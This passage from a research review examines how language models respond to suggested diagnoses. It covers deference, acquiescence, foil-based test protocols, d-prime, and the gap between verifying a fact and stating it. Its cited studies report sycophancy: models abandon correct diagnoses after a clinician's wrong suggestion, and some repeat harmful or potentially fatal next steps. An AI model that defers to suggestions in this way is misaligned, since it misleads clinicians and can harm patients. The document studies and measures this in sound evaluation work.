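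The actress experiment would be easy to adapt, preferably with a new case, since the original has been in print since 1995. A tester would first ask a model many times to list possible diagnoses, without suggesting any. In new conversations, the model would then divide 100% among two diagnoses and "none of the above", or among those options plus three more diagnoses: one it usually lists, one it never lists and one foil. If mentioning a diagnosis works by drawing attention to it, all three added diagnoses should gain probability, including the one the model would have thought of anyway. If it works as a reminder, the diagnosis the model never lists should gain most, provided it fits the evidence, and the foil should gain little.

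## Agreement with a suggested hypothesis, and how to control for it

When a doctor asks a model about scurvy, the question brings up the diagnosis, but who asks and how they word it can also affect the answer. The model may give scurvy a rating of 80 because the patient's diet and bruises suggest it, or partly because the doctor seems to suspect it.

A question can push a model towards yes by at least four routes, whatever the evidence:

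- The model may have a general bias to affirm.
- It may defer to the speaker.
- It may infer that scurvy must be relevant, because people rarely ask about a disease for no reason.
- It may copy the name from the prompt into its next list.

A model can sensibly defer to a user who suggests scurvy, or infer from the suggestion that scurvy is relevant, but both make it harder for a tester to tell whether the model connects scurvy with the findings.

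### Wording, speakers and relevance

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of what they believe. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same bias in five models, using mostly legal texts. One version of a task had the model call a contract clause "valid" or "void", and another had it answer yes or no to "Is this clause valid?" In English, the models rejected the first option (here, "valid") 31% to 203% more often in the yes/no format. Four of the five also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, so the bias seemed to be towards the word itself. A bias towards "no" would lower the rating for scurvy, so it can't explain a rating of 80.

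A model's agreement can still depend heavily on how a question is phrased, and a model that agrees less with one kind of leading question may agree more with another. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. On average, models agreed 48% of the time with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points. Compared with the neutral question alone, the model GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often with the "right?" version but 48 points more often when the user first announced a decision.

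Deference is easier to measure when the same claim comes from different speakers. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, put one sentence before a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability of each answer letter. Their measure starts from the lead that the model's own answer has over the named one:

lead = log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(named answer).

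The *push* is the amount by which the sentence reduces this lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the named answer 0.05, a lead of log 12, or about 2.5. If the sentence changes these to 0.40 and 0.20, the lead falls to 0.7 and the push is 1.8. The model still gives the same answer, so counting only changed answers would miss this effect.

The sentence "One of the listed options is B" shifted models toward B at least half as much as a professor's statement that the answer was B. In the final versions of three model families, a professor's or user's opinion shifted the log-odds two to four units further than this bare mention, which multiplies the odds by 7 to 55. In the Llama 3.1 family, the difference stayed at around one unit. Raising the probability of scurvy from one in six to 80% means multiplying its odds by 20, or adding three units, so a doctor's stated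 opinion might be enough in some models. However, these were mostly small models choosing a letter without reasoning first, and the sentence contained the letter they were about to write. This kind of priming should affect a second list more than a rating from 0 to 100, because a rating doesn't repeat the word "scurvy".

Larger and newer models defer too. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attached wrong claims to exam questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models could otherwise answer. The models adopted a claim more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than from the user, and more often when the source was described as having a better record of accuracy. Whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference. The models seem to have treated the claim as information,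 so removing the user as the audience is not enough to eliminate deference.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that information about a stated opinion reaches the end of the prompt early in the model's computation and biases which answer the model retrieves. Telling the model to ignore the opinion may therefore be a weak safeguard.

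The evidence that models infer relevance is weaker. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) describes relevance theory, which holds that listeners presume an utterance is worth their attention. A model that had learned this presumption could treat a question about scurvy as a hint. But *DRInQ* (2026) notes that models often take language literally even when the context supports an implied meaning, so the effect may be weaker in models than in people. A tester could check for it by telling the model that scurvy was chosen at random. Yao and colleagues' experiments include a similar sentence, in which the user picks an option at random. If the model rated scurvy lower after such a sentence, it had probably been treating the question as a hint.

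### Clinicians' lists with and without the diagnosis

The best evidence about copying in medicine comes from *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, by Lopez and colleagues (2026). They tested eight models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, running some models at several reasoning settings for a total of 21 variants. Each variant listed three to seven diagnoses for every case, 20 times in each of three conditions: with the case alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps added, and with misleading versions of both added.

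The expert's list always included the correct diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues made the misleading list by deleting that diagnosis without replacing it and swapping the expert's next steps for ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They prompted the model to do its own analysis and not mimic the clinician.

After expert reasoning, the inclusion rate rose in all 21 variants, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning effort to 44.2 for Qwen3-80B Instruct. After misleading reasoning, the rate fell by 5.4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 variants. GPT-4o's rate fell the most, from 56.6% to 26.8%.

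The misleading list didn't argue against the correct diagnosis. It simply left it out, and GPT-4o then left it out too in about half of the runs where it would otherwise have appeared. In a smaller experiment, Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists that practising clinicians had written for six other cases. For one of these cases, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 90.0% of runs by itself, but in only 2.2% after reading clinicians' lists that lacked it. A doctor who shares an incomplete list before asking for more ideas may therefore cause the omission. (The effect varied a lot by case. For three of the other four cases with such lists, GPT-4o included the diagnosis every time in both conditions.)

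The models may have gained 20.4 points because they recognized the correct diagnosis when the expert named it, or because they copied it. Lopez and colleagues explain that they cannot separate the two, because the correct diagnosis was one item on a list from which the models copied a good deal. Models shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list in 65.8% of runs before seeing it and in 93.5% afterwards. A model that copied every item without considering any of them would also include the correct one.

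Some of the published figures are close to what copying alone would produce. The share of the expert's diagnoses that appeared in Qwen3-80B Instruct's lists rose by 48.5 points, slightly more than the 44.2-point rise for the correct diagnosis. If the model had been picking out the correct diagnosis, that diagnosis would probably have gained more than the others. The comparison isn't decisive, because the correct diagnosis may have started from a higher rate and had less room to rise.

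The ranking is better evidence of reasoning, because copying a diagnosis from the expert's list doesn't by itself move it to the top, and expert input made every variant more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. But the expert's suggested next steps could also have helped. In a case of pernicious anaemia, they included a vitamin B12 test and tests for the stomach disease that causes the anaemia, so a model could have worked out the diagnosis from these even if the list had not named it.

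To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a third list that replaces the correct diagnosis with a plausible wrong one. If the models listed the wrong diagnosis nearly as often as the correct one, copying would explain most of the gain.

For next steps, the misleading versions provide a rough control of this kind. On average, model variants repeated 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps in more than half of their runs. They repeated harmful steps this consistently in about 22% of cases where the potential harm was mild or moderate, 9.7% where it was severe and 5.3% where it was death. This suggests that models do evaluate what they read, but they would have proposed many of the helpful steps anyway, and some variants were not very selective. GPT-4o repeated 95.8% of helpful steps in more than half of its runs, and it repeated 77.8% of the steps that could have led to death at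 least once.

### Reasoning effort and stated uncertainty

Reasoning reduced the harm from misleading lists in some models. After a misleading list, GPT-5's inclusion rate fell by 10.4 points without reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at the low, medium and high reasoning settings. Qwen3-80B's rate fell by 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent trend, losing 1.6 to 4.9 points depending on the setting, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate barely changed at either of its settings.

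Lopez and colleagues also tested prompts in which the clinician began by warning that the reasoning might contain errors and asking for an unbiased, independent analysis. With this change, GPT-5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash no longer lost accuracy after misleading lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs, compared with 67.3% before the change and 70.5% with no clinician input. The models still benefited from expert lists.

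The added text expresses doubt and repeats the request for independence, and either could have produced the improvement. Doubt by itself has mixed effects elsewhere. For example, models in Parikh's study agreed more with a tentative suggestion than with a confident one.

(The published example of the uncertain misleading prompt has a slip. It lists pernicious anaemia, the correct diagnosis, along with the expert's own next steps. The experiments probably used the right text, because inclusion rates after misleading lists stayed well below those after expert lists.)

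### Advice from clinicians, neighbours and panels

In Lopez and colleagues' main experiment, the clinician offered several diagnoses. Fang and colleagues tested a single wrong one in ROUNDS. After a model diagnosed one of the 1,035 cases, they told it either that several experienced clinicians had independently reached a different diagnosis, or that several neighbours with no medical training believed a different diagnosis was correct. The wrong diagnosis was the same in both conditions, and the advice contained no new findings. The model could change its answer, keep it or abstain.

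The last column below gives the share of wrong diagnoses that matched the clinicians' suggestion, counting only cases where the model had given the correct diagnosis before their advice.

| Model | Accuracy without advice | After neighbours | After clinicians | Replacements matching the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% | 87.9% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 56.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% | 49.2% |
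| **Qwen3-4B** | 45.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% | 73.3% |
| **MedGemma-27B** | 61.4% | 61.8% | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| **MedGemma-1.5-4B** | 44.7% | 40.6% | 20.9% | 90.6% |
| **Med42-70B** | 58.4% | 58.3% | 20.1% | 95.6% |
| **Med42-8B** | 46.2% | 42.3% | 7.7% | 96.4% |

Both prompts contain the wrong name, so its presence cannot explain the difference. The neighbours' advice hardly changed accuracy in most models. This result is compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that a bare mention shifts probabilities, since a small shift often leaves the answer unchanged.

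After the clinicians' advice, GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones and withdrew another 43 by abstaining, compared with 15 and 5 after the neighbours' advice. The four medical models deferred to clinicians much more than the three general ones did. Their training may have taught them to trust medical authority, but the two groups differ in other ways too.

The two prompts also differed in how confident the advice sounded. The clinicians had "concluded" after independent review, while the neighbours only "think". Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on GPT-5-mini, changing only the description of the source. Accuracy was 64.9% when the advice came from clinicians and 71.8% when it came from neighbours, a gap about half the size of the original. The difference in confidence probably accounts for the rest.

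In another experiment, one to four of five clinicians supported the correct diagnosis and the rest supported the wrong one. All seven models became more accurate with each extra clinician who supported the correct diagnosis. In a small test on 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 62% when one clinician was right and 96% when four were.

Fang and colleagues used a control to separate the effect of the votes from the effect of naming the diagnoses. Med42-8B scored 9.8% when the advice named only the wrong diagnosis, and 66.1% when it named both the correct and the wrong diagnosis without any votes. Guessing between the two names could account for most of that gain.

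The votes provide a better check for recognition. In the same control, Med42-8B scored 20.1% when one vote went to the correct diagnosis and 91.6% when four did, an average of 56%. GPT-5-mini scored 62.4% and 90.0%, an average of 76%. A model that ignored the patient and always followed the majority would average 50%, so with the votes balanced, Med42-8B used the medical evidence only slightly and GPT-5-mini used it considerably more.

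How the advice is presented can also matter. When one clinician supported the correct diagnosis, Qwen3.8-27B scored 46.0% with the panel summarised in a single sentence and 63.8% with each clinician speaking separately, while GPT-5-mini's score barely changed.

### A protocol with foils

To test whether a model recognizes a correct hypothesis when it is suggested, a researcher should start with cases in which the model has repeatedly omitted that hypothesis from open-ended lists of possible explanations. The researcher then suggests the correct hypothesis in one new conversation and an incorrect one in another, with otherwise identical wording. The incorrect hypothesis should also be missing from the model's lists. Otherwise the test would compare a hypothesis the model had omitted with one it had already listed.

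Suggesting a hypothesis in a new conversation matters because models are much easier to sway once they have answered. Yao and colleagues tested trained chat models on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the models adopted X on 12% to 52% of the questions. When it came as a reply to the model's answer, they adopted X on 61% to 100%. A doctor who reads a model's list of diagnoses and then replies "I think it's scurvy" is using the second format.

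An earlier hypothesis can still bias a new conversation if it shaped the evidence collected. In *CLIMB* (2026), a model plays a doctor and questions a patient. At each turn, a separate model call assesses what the evidence supports, using the transcript but not the doctor's hypotheses. In one analysis, the doctor's opening diagnosis led an equally severe second condition by 8 points at the start and 16 at the end, apparently because the doctor's questions had followed that diagnosis. The analysis covered only 54 cases, and the 16-point figure is very uncertain. Still, a tester studying an agent should give every new conversation the same complete file, not just what the agent chose to collect.

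The foils have to come from the same cases in which the model omitted the correct explanation. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that suggestions sway models more when their original answer is wrong. This is a reason to expect models to agree unusually often with *any* suggested explanation when they omitted the correct one, so a low rate of agreement with foils in easy cases would be falsely reassuring.

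Foils should also be about as plausible as the correct hypothesis. Lopez and colleagues had clinicians argue for wrong diagnoses of different quality, and 20 of the 21 variants yielded more often to the plausible ones. If a tester used only absurd foils, any model would look discerning. Shapira and colleagues asked another model to pick the most plausible wrong answer to each question, which takes little effort and works for large sets of questions. A tester can also use the same diagnosis as the correct answer in one case and the foil in another. For example, scurvy can be the correct diagnosis for the bruised man and the foil for a patient with similar bruises and a different disease. This controls for how familiar, serious or rare scurvy is.

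The tester should present each pair of names in several wordings and with several sources, such as a neutral question, a doctor's suspicion and a random draw, and compare scurvy with the foil within each version. Comparing a leading question with a neutral one is less reliable because the result depends on how the neutral question is worded. In Parikh's experiments, agreement with the neutral version ranged from 31% to 71% depending on its wording, enough to make the same models look resistant to suggestion or largely unaffected by it.

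Some conversations should name only wrong hypotheses, because otherwise a model could learn or assume that one of them is always correct. Telling the model how often the named hypothesis is correct may not help. In *Represented but misread* (2026), some models reacted too strongly to a stated base rate and others too weakly, and how much they reacted depended on the wording.

Finally, the tester should check whether the model's later choices are consistent with a high rating. In a new conversation, the tester could ask the model to choose between scurvy, leukaemia, the foil and "none of these", or to decide which test to order next. If the model rates scurvy at 80 but never picks it or orders a vitamin C level, the rating probably reflects agreeableness, or how well scurvy fits the case, more than a belief that the man has scurvy.

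### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d-prime

*Signal detection theory* separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Say that a model endorses a hypothesis if it rates it at least as high as its own first choice. The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of correct hypotheses it endorses when they are named, and the *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of foils it endorses. The measure of discrimination is

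*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

pronounced "d-prime". The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) ≈ 1. A model that endorses foils as often as correct hypotheses has a *d*′ of zero, however often it says yes.

Suppose a model has omitted the correct diagnosis in 30 cases. It endorses 18 of those diagnoses when a tester names them, but also 9 of 30 matched foils. The hit rate is 60%, the false-alarm rate is 30%, and

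*d*′ = 0.25 − (−0.52) ≈ 0.78.

Without foils, the tester might have reported that the model recognised 60% of the diagnoses it had missed. The foils suggest that in about 9 of the 18 endorsements, the model would have endorsed any plausible name, so only the other 9 or so are evidence of recognition.

The number of diagnoses the model recognised could be higher than 9, because it may have recognised some that it would have endorsed anyway. If it endorses everything it recognises and 30% of the rest, the share it recognises is

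(*H* − *F*) / (1 − *F*) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%,

or about 13 of the 30. The other 5 endorsements would then be suggestion alone.

The ratio of the two rates is more useful to a user. The model is twice as likely to endorse a correct diagnosis as a foil, so an endorsement doubles the odds that the diagnosis is correct. If the doctor thought scurvy had a one in six chance before asking, a yes should raise that to about 29%, far short of 80%. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates is wide, running from about 6 to 54 percentage points if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent.

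Now suppose that a more leading question raises the endorsements to 24 correct diagnoses and 16 foils. The hit rate is now 80%, but recognition has barely improved, because *d*′ is 0.76, almost the same as before. The question has only lowered the model's *criterion*, which is how strong the evidence must be before it says yes. *Represented but misread* found that attempts to bias language models' answers mainly changed the criterion but also changed *d*′ somewhat, so two models' scores should be compared only on identical prompts.

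A tester who collects ratings instead of yes/no answers can calculate how often a correct diagnosis gets a higher rating than a foil, which doesn't require choosing a cut-off. Under the usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread, a *d*′ of 0.78 corresponds to about 71%, where 50% is chance.

Lopez and colleagues' experiments on disagreement show why both rates are necessary. A clinician argued for the correct final diagnosis when a model had picked a wrong one, and for a plausible alternative when the model had picked the correct one. The *d*′ values below are calculated from the published rates.

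| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 without reasoning** | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.2 |
| **GPT-5 with reasoning** | 26.3% | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| **Qwen3-80B Instruct** | 93.5% | 74.6% | 0.9 |
| **Qwen3-80B Thinking** | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.3 |

Reasoning made both models much harder to persuade, but there is no sign that it made them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern across models. Claude Opus 5 followed a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. A model that seldom accepts a doctor's mistaken idea may also reject a correct one.

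The *d*′ values in the table are probably too high because the correct suggestions went to models that had been wrong, which are easier to sway, and the wrong suggestions went to models that had been right. The experiments also excluded runs in which the model hadn't listed the correct diagnosis, so they measure how models respond to arguments about diagnoses they had already listed.

### Controls missing from earlier studies

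Most of the studies of supplied answers include part of this protocol. The table gives the most important control each one lacks for measuring recognition.

| Kind of study | What the model saw | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| **Exam questions with options** (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | Correct and wrong answers together | Sets of options with no correct answer |
| **Referral letters** (Buckley and colleagues) | Whatever disease the doctor mentioned | The same letters with a wrong disease |
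| **Debugging hints** (Shi and colleagues) | A detailed description of the correct cause | An equally detailed description of a wrong cause |
| **Ranking research hypotheses** (Rajwal and colleagues) | The published hypothesis and 15 rivals | Each hypothesis rated alone in a new conversation |
| **Clinicians' lists** (Lopez and colleagues) | The correct diagnosis among several wrong ones | The same list with a foil in place of the correct diagnosis |
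| **Advice on a diagnosis** (Fang and colleagues) | A wrong diagnosis, alone or beside the correct one | The correct diagnosis alone |

The exam questions and the research hypotheses include many wrong alternatives, and nobody suggests an answer that the model might defer to. But the model receives all the candidates at once, so these studies provide little evidence of how it would rate a single candidate presented alone.

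The debugging hints and the referral letters have the opposite weakness. An agent that fixes more bugs after reading the correct cause may have recognised that the cause was correct, or may have followed the hint without judging it.

Fang and colleagues carefully measured how often models adopt a wrong diagnosis when it is suggested (the false alarm rate), but not how often they adopt a correct one (the hit rate), because they never suggested the correct diagnosis by itself. Rerunning the clinicians' prompt with the correct diagnosis, on the cases each model had got wrong, would measure the hit rate. To make the two rates comparable, the wrong diagnosis would also have to be suggested on those cases, since the published adoption rates come from cases the models had got right.

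Lopez and colleagues may already have the data to test whether models recognize diagnoses they omitted, because every variant wrote 20 lists for each case without any clinician's input. A researcher could take the cases in which a variant never listed the correct diagnosis and count how often it did so after receiving the expert's list. The researcher could then compare that with the count for wrong diagnoses on the expert's list that the variant had also never mentioned. If the correct diagnosis appeared in 70% of later lists and the wrong ones in 65%, the variant would mostly have been copying the expert's list. If the wrong ones appeared in only 20%, it would have been choosing among the expert's diagnoses.

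## How a known explanation fails to reach the output

If a model endorses scurvy far more often than a matched foil, it must have learned something that connects scurvy with the patient's findings. If it still leaves scurvy off its list, generation failure is one possible reason. The clearest evidence of generation failure comes from isolated facts, because researchers can control whether a model has learned them and then check whether it can state them.

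### Early measurements of the gap

In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models contradict themselves in this way. A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, so they sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, or presented two texts in random order. GPT-4's judgments matched its answers 76% of the time overall and 95% of the time on trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

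A test like this can't detect an omission, because the model only checks answers it has written. *RankAlign* extends the measurement to answers that a model would rarely write. Each candidate answer gets two scores:

generator score = log [*p*(answer | question) / (1 − *p*(answer | question))]

validator score = log [*p*(yes | question, answer) / *p*(no | question, answer)]

For longer answers, the generator score uses only the first token. In a consistent model, the two scores rise and fall together, so their correlation is close to 1. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model, the correlation was 0.76 on questions about categories (such as what kind of thing a poodle is) and 0.58 on questions about synonyms. Among correct answers alone, it fell to 0.55 and 0.33. So this model's likelihood of producing a correct synonym is a poor guide to how strongly it rates that synonym as correct.

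The same work includes a training method that adjusts the yes/no scores to match the generator's, which raised the correlation by about 0.32 on average. In the scurvy case, this could remove the contradiction by lowering the model's rating of 80, and the doctor would lose the only sign that something was missing. Training generation to follow judgment instead would be more useful here. That worked on categories, but on synonyms it lowered the correlation from 0.58 to 0.47.

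### Facts that models confirm before they can state them

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied where the gap comes from by teaching models 150 facts they could not have seen before, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The researchers trained models of two sizes from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on ten differently worded sentences per fact, with no questions in the training data. After each pass through the data, they asked the models what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali does, and whether some other answer is right.

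Models in every family went through a period of training when they could verify facts well above chance but state almost none of them. More training usually closed this gap, though Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end. Training loss, which developers normally monitor, fell steadily throughout and did not show the gap.

One reason may be that answering a yes/no question requires a choice between two words, while writing a name requires several correct tokens in a row. If a name has four tokens and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it writes the whole name 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

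Davidson and colleagues also asked whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria. Accuracy on these questions stayed close to its starting value, so the models were not just saying yes to a familiar name. Each yes/no question was asked in two forms, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, which guards against a general bias towards yes.

Next, they trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. Learning about other things could therefore leave a model able to recognise a disease but no longer able to name it.

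In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training. The models began giving the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. Suppose a new version of a database raises the default connection limit from 100 to 200. A model in this state would answer 200 when asked for the limit, but would answer yes both when asked if it is 100 and when asked if it is 200.

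As with scurvy, the model then never produces the old answer but accepts it when somebody names it, even though this answer is wrong. Foils for software faults and medical conditions should therefore include outdated explanations, since a model may recognise those from its training too.

### The same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues could not control what GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 learned, so they used facts that people have written about to different extents. They asked the models for closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Share prices get the most coverage and lottery numbers the least, and recent events generally get more than older ones. The results fell into three regimes.

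| Amount of training text | Confirms the fact? | States the fact? | Where this tended to occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Too little** | No | No | Older events with little coverage |
| **Intermediate** | Yes, fairly reliably | Often not | NBA games from around 2013 |
| **Plenty** | Yes | Yes | Recent events with good coverage |

Lottery numbers never fully reached the last regime. The order matches the order in the experiments with invented facts, although the amount of training text is inferred from the topic and the year.

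When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When given a score to judge, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two fans remember different scores and one of them is right, the model will accept the right score and reject the wrong one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88). Some of this advantage over direct recall may come from partial knowledge, since a model that recalls only that the home team won can reject any score in which that team lost.

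Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state by asking which songs held which places in the Billboard Hot 100. Models had more trouble rejecting a song that held the same place the week before or after than rejecting another song from the top ten. But this could reflect a vague memory for dates, especially in Gemini 3 Flash, which mistakenly accepted songs from the earlier and later weeks about equally often.

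### Discounting a model that always says yes

A raw accuracy figure for yes/no questions can flatter a model that knows nothing. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score that a model could get by always giving the same answer. If *α* is the share of proposed answers that are wrong, the model's utility as a verifier is

*V* = (1 − *α*) × *P*(yes | correct answer) + *α* × *P*(no | wrong answer),

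and the corrected utility is

*V*′ = *V* − max(*α*, 1 − *α*).

When half the proposals are wrong, GPT 5.4's results on the basketball scores give *V* = 0.84 and *V*′ = 0.34. When only one in ten is wrong, *V* is about 0.81 but *V*′ is −0.09, so a fan who is right nine times out of ten would do better to trust every memory than to discard the ones the model rejects.

The same correction applies to *UQ*, whose experiments suggest that validation improves faster than generation as models get stronger. On 500 very hard exam questions, o3 answered about 20% correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. Most of those answers were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored higher. In another experiment, 13% of the answers were right, so rejecting everything would have scored 87%. The most accurate validator, a combination of two models that checked each answer several times,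 scored 85.4%.

Much of the improvement also seems to come from spotting wrong answers. With a simple prompt to judge the answers, o3-mini accepted 97% of the right ones, but its overall accuracy was only 24% because it also accepted most of the wrong ones. The stronger o3 reached 58% accuracy and accepted 78% of the right answers. To judge whether a model will recognise an omitted diagnosis, a user needs the acceptance rate for right answers, which fell here as accuracy rose.

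### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned a fact or because it learned the fact but can't retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can supply the missing piece after reading the preceding passage. It counts as knowing the fact only if it can also answer ordinary questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning first.

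These definitions make the gap look larger than it is. Storage requires success on either of two tasks, while knowledge requires success on all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would be counted as storing 99% of facts but knowing only 66%. A gap remains on narrower measures, though. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed that order.

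Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from rarely visited pages, nearly as many as from popular ones (99.5%). But it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. If medical knowledge follows this pattern, a model may leave a rare disease off a list of possible diagnoses even though it has learned about the disease.

When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not otherwise recall, but at most about 20% of facts they had not stored. Their repeated answers also became more consistent, so the gain didn't come from more varied guesses. But in Davidson and colleagues' tests, more reasoning effort barely changed how often models could state a fact. Those tests compared different amounts of reasoning and mostly concerned numbers, which offer fewer associations to reason through.

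In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) traced many of these failures to the first token of the answer. Across 16 open models, supplying that token and letting the model continue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Supplying a random first token lowered accuracy.

The hint also provides information. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that fit the same type of answer and were about as probable before the hint. They used questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates. Four models continued the correct token more confidently than the incorrect one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

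However, the models recognised the right start only when it was compared with a foil. They were usually even more confident when they continued their own wrong start, so searching through possible first letters without the answer key gained little. In the scurvy case, this would be like rating scurvy above Cushing's syndrome but below leukaemia. Such a model has some relevant knowledge, but it does not rate the omitted diagnosis highly.

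### From single facts to diagnosis

Diagnosis depends on factual recall, so some of these results should carry over. Reference works usually start with a disease and list its effects, as in "scurvy causes bruising". A doctor's question starts with the bruising and asks for the disease, which resembles the reversed questions that models find harder. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reversed questions were no harder than the others when models could choose from several answers. Naming scurvy may help for the same reason, because the model can then work from the disease to its effects. (Case reports often run from findings to diagnosis, so models do learn some of these links in the useful direction.)

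But the model has to combine several facts to reach the answer. It has to connect a diet of toast and tea with a lack of vitamin C, connect that lack with bruising, and notice that normal clotting tests make several other diagnoses less likely. It then has to weigh scurvy against other diseases that cause similar symptoms. Davidson and colleagues left out questions that require several steps, because errors in reasoning would be hard to separate from errors in recall.

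They also distinguish the factual gap from a computational one, which arises because checking a solution can take much less work than finding it. Diagnosis probably involves both gaps. A model can compare one named disease with the findings quite easily, but it must search among thousands to find that disease unaided. Being given the name helps more with judging how well the disease fits the findings than with judging how probable it is, because probability also depends on the alternatives.

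The studies of isolated facts are therefore strong evidence that a model can store facts about scurvy's effects and fail to produce its name, but much weaker evidence that a model has already inferred that this man probably has scurvy. A model that had not made this inference would have the same stored facts and could use them once a doctor named the disease.

### Rare answers in repeated samples

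Running a model repeatedly is the obvious way to look for an answer that it has learned but seldom writes. If each run independently gives the answer with probability *p*, all *n* runs miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls slowly as *n* grows when *p* is small.

| Probability per run | Absent from 10 runs | Absent from 100 runs | Absent from 1,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
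|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 35% | Under 0.01% | Practically 0% | 29 |
| **0.01** | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | 299 |
| **0.001** | 99% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |

If an explanation has a 0.001 probability of appearing in each run, there is about a 37% chance that it will be missing from all 1,000 lists, so its absence doesn't prove that the model could never produce it.

Repeating the same prompt can make a miss more likely. Suppose that, out of 100 phrasings of the case, one gives the model a 10% chance per run of mentioning scurvy and the other 99 give it no chance. The average probability is still 0.001. A tester who picks a phrasing at random for every run will miss scurvy in 1,000 runs 37% of the time, as before, but a tester who picks one phrasing at random and uses it for every run will miss scurvy 99% of the time.

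Even when the right answer appears among several attempts, it still has to be selected. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, a 2026 study of geometry problems, at least one of 16 attempts was right for 68.93% of problems, but an automatic selection method chose a right answer for only 37.99%. When just one attempt was right, the method selected it 4.87% of the time. An explanation that appears only once in many runs is easy to dismiss as noise, and sometimes it is noise. A critic model rejected the reasoning behind most of the correct geometry answers that it checked, so an occasional right answer may be a lucky guess.

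### How writing a list adds to the problem

A list gives the right explanation several chances to appear, but each entry affects the chances of those that follow. Suppose scurvy has a 4% chance of filling each place in a list of five, provided it hasn't already appeared. It will then appear 18% of the time (1 − 0.96⁵). If the list opens with leukaemia and continues with other blood disorders, the chance might fall to 1% for each of the remaining four places, and scurvy would appear only 8% of the time. If the model instead avoids repeating similar diseases, the chance might rise to 8% for each of those places, and scurvy would appear 31% of the time.

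List length also matters, because models learn from human writing, where lists tend to have three, five or ten items. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes a related difficulty in extracting every relevant item from a text. A model that writes freely has no principled way to tell when its list is complete, so it may stop early even if it has implicitly recognised further items.

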